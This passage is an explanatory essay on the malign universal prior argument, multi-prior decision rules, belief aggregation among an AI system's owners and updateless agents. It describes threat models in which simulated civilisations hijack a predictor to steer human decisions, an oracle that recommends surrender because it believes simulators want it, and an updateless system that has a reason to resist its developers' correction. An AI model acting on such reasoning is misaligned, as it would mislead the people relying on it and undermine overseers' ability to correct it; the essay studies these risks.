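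The shortest program that outputs our observations might do so indirectly, by simulating another world. Xu compares this to a programming language in which you must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add a command that runs it.

The argument has five steps:

1. Some short programs produce worlds with intelligent life. Xu guesses that the Game of Life, a starting pattern and a rule for which cell to read might take about 16 bytes together.
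2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, and infer that their world has a noticeable weight in other people's universal priors.
3. They work out which parts of their world a short program would probably read as its output, and take control of those parts.
4. They look for important decisions that people elsewhere make with a universal prior, and simulate the events leading up to them.
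5. They write out correct predictions until the decision arrives, then write whatever will produce the decision they want.

Until the last step, their predictions are as good as those of the honest program, so no evidence counts against them. The relative weight of the two programs then depends only on their lengths. Suppose the honest program takes 400 bits for our laws and 200 for the location of the keyboard, 600 in total. The other program takes 130 bits for its own world and 400 for ours, but its inhabitants simulate only important decisions, so picking out this one takes only 30 more. The total is 560 bits, which gives their program 2^40 (about a trillion) times the weight of the honest one, so the system would be almost certain of whatever they wrote.

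In this invented case, the inhabitants save 170 bits on the location and use 130 to specify their world. Xu estimates that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, and that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits the inhabitants. Concentrating on those cases gains them a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits. That is less than the 128 bits needed to specify even a 16-byte world, so they must also save many bits by ignoring places where nobody is making decisions, such as the insides of stars.

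The choice of reference machine matters because a world that takes 130 bits to describe on one machine may take thousands on another. A world's inhabitants can influence only people whose machine makes that world simple, so they would target those people. In a story Christiano tells in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), our descendants discover that a Turing machine with only 22 states could produce their physics. They have learned that perhaps one civilisation in a million uses Turing machines to define its universal prior, so they spend a tiny part of their resources trying to influence such civilisations.

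A developer can't avoid this by choosing a natural-looking machine, since outsiders could guess it more easily. Xu suggests using precise details of history to choose the machine, so that outsiders would have to simulate that history to find out which worlds it gives more weight. This would work only if none of them had enough computing power to run such simulations.

The limit on total prediction error still applies. With an honest program of 600 bits, the system's shortfalls can add up to at most about 416 over all time. If the inhabitants make a definite prediction that turns out to be false, their program loses all its weight. But a single false prediction could persuade people to hand over control of something they can't get back.

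### Replies to the argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because it contains no instruction to cheat. It contains the laws of a world, and the cheating follows from what that world's inhabitants want.

A critic of Christiano's story objected that the inhabitants can't know which part of their world the program reads. Suppose a Turing machine has 80 instructions, each of which might print 0, 1 or nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and nothing the inhabitants can observe reduces it. Christiano replied that this affects the honest program too, because hardly any short rule for reading a universe picks out one particular camera on Earth. The inhabitants only have to be easier to read than the camera. They could try many methods at once, such as arranging matter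 in star-sized patterns or controlling the most energetic events in their universe. Nobody knows how to calculate whether a camera or such a pattern takes fewer bits to find.

*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) starts from the fact that nobody can compute a universal prior. The inhabitants of a computable world can't simulate anyone who uses one exactly, so they can only look for people who use approximations. A practical approximation has to give answers in a reasonable time and would probably favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe before printing anything is extremely slow, so it would get little weight.

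A commenter replied that the inhabitants don't need an exact simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of competence the government will trust without building a copy of it. The commenter also denied that all good methods of prediction favour fast computations, since physicists accept theories whose consequences take an enormous amount of computation to work out.

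In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he used to reject the argument because any good reasons the universal prior gives to think we are in a simulation are reasons we should take seriously too. In that case, nobody has attacked the predictor. He partly changed his mind because a Solomonoff predictor doesn't assume it is running on a computer. A hypothesis that directly describes our universe therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on a machine and not from a dust cloud. A hypothesis in which the inhabitants of another universe choose the predictions can omit most of those bits, because these inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers. This advantage rests on a mistake, since anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it.

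Wyeth also quotes a version by Dai in which an advanced civilisation runs a trillion simulations of another world. Each simulation takes about as many bits to pick out as the real world, so together they outweigh it a trillion to one. Wyeth replies that the civilisation would intervene only at important moments, and that moments simple enough to pick out become rarer over time. People would eventually learn that nobody was intervening, though perhaps only after many years. He still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the other world would have to be simple, produce life early, have a lot of computing power, and contain people who care about universes they will never see.

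In a review of Xu's post, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argued that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior to any system that favours simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as directly about its own observations, and can reason well enough about what other universes contain. Neural networks could meet these conditions. She thinks a robust defence probably has to change the second condition, so that hypotheses describe a world that includes the system.

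*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that even that may not be enough. Aliens could build many predictors and feed them the data a human-built predictor receives. A predictor that asked which machine it was would conclude that it was probably one of the aliens'. Telling it to ignore simulations might not help, because the aliens could keep real people in zoos instead.

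### Matolcsi's oracle

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) makes the argument without the universal prior. In the example, humanity is deciding whether to fight some aliens or accept their unjust demands. People ask an AI oracle how likely it is that their president will approve of each choice ten years later. By ordinary estimates, humanity would win a war. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation. It recommends surrender because it thinks the simulators probably share the aliens' values and will show it an approving president only if it does so.

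Suppose there are 1,000 simulations for every real case. In reality, the president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of surrender with probability 0.1. In the simulations, the president always approves of surrender and never of war. The oracle's probability of approval is then about 0.001 for war and 0.999 for surrender.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking for a probability at all. The real decision affects whole planets, while a decision in a simulation that takes little computation affects almost nothing. If a good result is worth 1,000,000 in reality and 1 in each simulation, war is worth 900,000. Surrender is worth 100,000 from the real case plus 1,000 from the simulations, or 101,000 in total. People should therefore fight, even if they agree with the oracle that they are probably in a simulation.

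This answer depends on how much the simulations matter. If a good result in each simulation were worth 1,000, because the simulators handed out large rewards, surrender would have a value of 1,100,000 and be the better choice. The oracle's developers have to decide how much simulated outcomes count, because its skill at prediction can't determine that.

Matolcsi's 2026 version, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, concerns our own situation. We seem to live in the millennium in which our species either spreads to many planets or dies out. Each species passes through such a period at most once, and the minds that live through it use a tiny fraction of the universe's resources. Even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance of an advanced civilisation using a billionth of its resources to simulate such minds, Matolcsi thinks the simulated minds would vastly outnumber the real ones.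 He expects the same problem with every formal prior he can think of, so choosing a better reference machine wouldn't remove it.

In 2024 he also conceded that this probably doesn't matter in the near future, because a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons. The argument is most useful as a warning about much more capable systems that act on their predictions without anyone checking them.

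### Guarding against the worst of several priors

A developer who doesn't trust any single prior could give the system several. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for making decisions with several priors in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every prior and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

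The rule explains a common choice that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single prior for the second urn can explain this, because it would have to give red and black each a probability below one half. Someone who follows the rule, with priors for red that range from 0.4 to 0.6, judges a bet on either colour from the second urn by its lowest chance of winning, 0.4, and so prefers the first urn, where the chance is 0.5.

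Suppose an AI system decides whether to open a dam's gates before a storm. Opening them has utility 6 if the storm is severe and 4 if it is mild. Keeping the reservoir full has utility −10 if the storm is severe and 10 if it is mild. The system has three priors:

| Prior probability of a severe storm | Open the gates | Keep the reservoir full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 2 |
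| worst case | 4.2 | 2 |

The system opens the gates. If it averaged the three priors instead, it would put the probability of a severe storm at about 0.23. It would then keep the reservoir full, because that would be worth 5.33 and opening the gates would be worth 4.47.

The worst-case rule protects the town if 0.4 is the right probability, but leaves it 3.8 units worse off if 0.1 is. The protection also depends on which priors the developers include. Without the prior of 0.4, the worst-case values are 4.2 for opening the gates and 6 for a full reservoir, so the system keeps the reservoir full. If they include every probability from 0 to 1, only the worst outcome of each option counts, and the system never accepts even a tiny risk of a disaster it could avoid.

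This problem is more serious when the priors cover all possible worlds. Some universal priors give a lot of weight to worlds where an agent goes to hell for opening the gates, and others to worlds where it goes to hell for keeping them closed. With both kinds in the set, the two options have almost equally terrible worst cases, and the rule gives little guidance. The developers have to exclude some priors as unreasonable, just as someone with a single universal prior has to exclude some reference machines.

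An AI system is smaller than the world that contains it, so the true description of the world may be too complicated to be among its hypotheses. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, addresses this problem by allowing a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. The system then plans for the worst distribution in the set.

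In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan gives the example of an agent that sees a sequence of bits and can understand the even-numbered ones but not the odd-numbered ones. An ordinary Bayesian might treat each odd bit as a fair coin flip. If a third of the odd bits are 1s in the long run, the Bayesian has given probability zero to what happened. An infra-Bayesian can use a set that allows many distributions for the odd bits, including one that fits this outcome. It can then learn the pattern in the even bits and use it, without relying on any assumption about the odd ones.

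An agent's plans can become inconsistent if it updates every distribution in the set and then plans for the worst one, because the worst distribution may have changed. Under Kosoy and Appel's updating rule, the agent therefore keeps a record of what its plan would have earned in the branches that didn't occur. This makes it resemble an updateless agent.

Infra-Bayesianism lets a system represent its ignorance about part of the world while keeping its knowledge of the rest. But someone still has to choose the sets of distributions that serve as hypotheses and decide how much weight each set gets. A hypothesis that allowed every distribution for every bit would never be wrong, and it would give the agent no information about what to expect.

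### When the people served disagree

The developers could instead take the weights from the people affected by the system's decisions. But these people may agree on an act for incompatible reasons.

Suppose Ann farms upstream of Ben, and they ask an AI system whether to dig a canal between their farms. In a wet decade, the canal would drain Ann's fields and flood Ben's, giving her a utility of 10 and him −20. In a dry decade, it would take water Ann needs and bring it to Ben, giving her −20 and him 10. Ann thinks the probability of a wet decade is 0.9, and Ben thinks it is 0.1. Each expects the canal to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both want it.

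But their utilities add up to −10 in every kind of decade, so if the system averages their beliefs and adds their utilities, it refuses to dig a canal that everyone wants. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity".

Methods other than averaging face a similar problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979), Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser considered groups that form their probabilities only from the members' probabilities and their utilities only from the members' utilities. They also required the group to adopt any probabilities that all members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that the group can meet all these conditions only by always adopting one particular member's probabilities.

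In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Mongin dropped the requirement to combine beliefs and values separately. He assumed only that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's conditions and that the group respects unanimous preferences. If the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, the group's preferences must then match one member's. With a slightly stronger unanimity condition, no group preferences satisfy all the assumptions.

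One solution is to disregard spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group need follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then average beliefs and add up utilities, with suitable weights for each person. With equal weights for Ann and Ben, the group rejects the canal, and they share the consequences if the averaged belief is wrong.

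The researcher Andrew Critch kept the unanimity condition and asked what it would require of a machine with several owners. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), he considers efficient policies, for which no alternative looks better to one owner and at least as good to the others, each judging by her own prior. By the same geometry as in the complete class theorem, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities. For Ann and Ben, the sum is

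a × (Ann's expected utility by her prior) + b × (Ben's expected utility by his prior),

where a and b are positive numbers that they settle when they agree to share the system. After an observation, the part of each expected utility that the system can still affect is multiplied by the probability that the owner's prior gave to that observation. So each owner's influence grows or shrinks according to how well her prior predicted what the system saw.

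Suppose the starting weights a and b are equal, and Ann gave a wet winter a probability of 0.9 while Ben gave it 0.1. After a wet winter, the system counts Ann's interests nine times as much as Ben's. If they give the next winter the same probabilities as before and it is also wet, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. If Ann and Ben had identical priors, they would always give what happened the same probability, so the ratio would never change.

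Ben would agree to this because he expects to get more than he would from an even split. Suppose the system has ten hours of work to divide, and an hour is worth one unit to either of them. An even split gives Ann and Ben 5 units each. Under a policy that gives all ten hours to Ann after a wet winter and to Ben after a dry one, each expects 9 units and thinks the other is making a bad bet.

After a few wet winters, Ben's interests hardly count, although he needs the system's help as much as before. If he had given wet winters probability zero, his interests would not count at all. A person with a bad prior therefore loses influence over the system as well as accuracy, and he does not get that influence back once he has learned better. Ben might reasonably want a minimum share, even though both of them would have expected to do better without one.

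Critch's policy avoids Mongin's result because the group's utilities vary from state to state. The policy counts Ann's welfare more in wet worlds and Ben's more in dry ones. An observer couldn't tell whether the system was settling a bet about the weather or valued Ann's welfare more when it rained. The system would also dig the canal, because Ann and Ben each expect to gain 7 units from it, even though their total would fall by 10 whatever the weather.

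### Leaving the weights open

If weights on possible worlds are partly values, as Dai and Matolcsi suggest, then giving an AI system a permanent prior settles early the moral question of how much each world matters. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asks whether an AI that approximated Solomonoff's method would do as well as any other agent we could build, even if we wouldn't consider its beliefs correct. On the caring view, such an AI might predict well and still sacrifice worlds we care about for worlds we don't.

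In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi treats the choice of weights like any other moral question he hasn't resolved. He hopes for a "Long Reflection", a period once the world is safer in which people can think, talk and consult AI advisers they trust. Until then, he mostly tries to keep options open for himself and people with similar values. When he can't postpone an irreversible decision, he uses his best guess at the weights he would eventually endorse and takes other people's values into account.

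An updateless system could make this kind of revision impossible. Suppose its developers mistakenly give wet worlds a weight of 0.99 and dry worlds 0.01. In most situations, the mistake does no harm. For example, the system still plants crops that need little water when it sees a drought.

But suppose that in wet worlds somebody predicts the system's policy and gives it 1 unit if it would give up 50 units in dry worlds. By the system's initial weights, this policy is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 units. The system therefore gives up the 50 units even when it knows its own world is dry, and does so again whenever it gets a similar offer.

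The developers may later decide that the two kinds of world deserve equal weight. The same policy is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5. But the system still judges by its initial weights, under which changing the policy loses 0.49, so it has a reason to resist the correction that no observation will remove. A system that updated on the drought would refuse such offers, but it would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, which is why some researchers want updateless systems.

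Developers could avoid fixing the numbers by telling the system to use whatever weights people would endorse after reflection. The system could then try to find out what the right weights are and treat correction as evidence about them. The developers would still have to specify whose reflection counts and under what conditions. An updateless system might also judge that reflection by its initial weights, and prefer the conclusions people would have reached in a wet world to those they actually reach in a dry one.

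A system that leaves the weights open still has to decide what to do today. It can postpone some decisions and choose acts that people can reverse, but waiting sometimes eliminates options. The main advantage of this proposal is that a mistake in the weights doesn't have to be permanent.

### Forecasting rain and weighing simulations

For everyday forecasts, the proposals should rarely give different answers for long. Suppose one system starts by giving a new model of the weather even odds, another starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, and each day's weather is twice as likely if the model is right. After twenty days, the odds in favour of the model are about a million to 1 for the first system and about 1,000 to 1 for the second, so both will rely on it. Ann and Ben would also come to agree about wet winters if each had given some weight to every possible long-run frequency. Agreement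 may never come if someone starts out certain of something false, and Neth warns that computable approximations of a universal prior may never converge. But a developer can test a weather forecaster on past data and replace it if it does badly.

Evidence can't settle whether we live in an ordinary world or a perfect simulation of one, since both hypotheses predict the same observations. A simulation in which someone will intervene tomorrow also predicts the same observations until the intervention.

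Matolcsi's treatment of religion shows that evidence may matter little even when it seems relevant. He starts from the 20% of his influence that he gives to worlds not based on simple physics. He divides this by 100 because existing religions require God to reveal himself only halfway, by 5 because most of them attach little importance to the very long-term future, and by 3 because they omit much of what he values. That leaves about 1 in 10,000. Learning of an apparent miracle that is hard to explain would barely change this number, because we would expect nearly the same reports from a world of strange coincidences as from one where God performs only occasional miracles.

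This number is a share of what he can influence, not a probability. Because he limits how much utility each distribution can contribute, a religion also cannot outweigh everything else by promising an infinite reward. A system that multiplied an ordinary probability by an unlimited utility would lack this protection.

A developer could follow Matolcsi's practice of answering ordinary questions on the assumption that the world is material and not a simulation. The system would then forecast rain without considering what simulators might want. This assumption can be a good basis for action even if it is unlikely, because decisions probably matter much more if it is true.

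Getting a system to use the assumption may be harder than stating it. If developers train a system to predict its next observation accurately, telling it to ignore simulations may not change its predictions, since simulators could give their copies the same instruction. The developers would need to build the assumption into how the system evaluates outcomes, and checking its weather forecasts wouldn't show whether they had succeeded.
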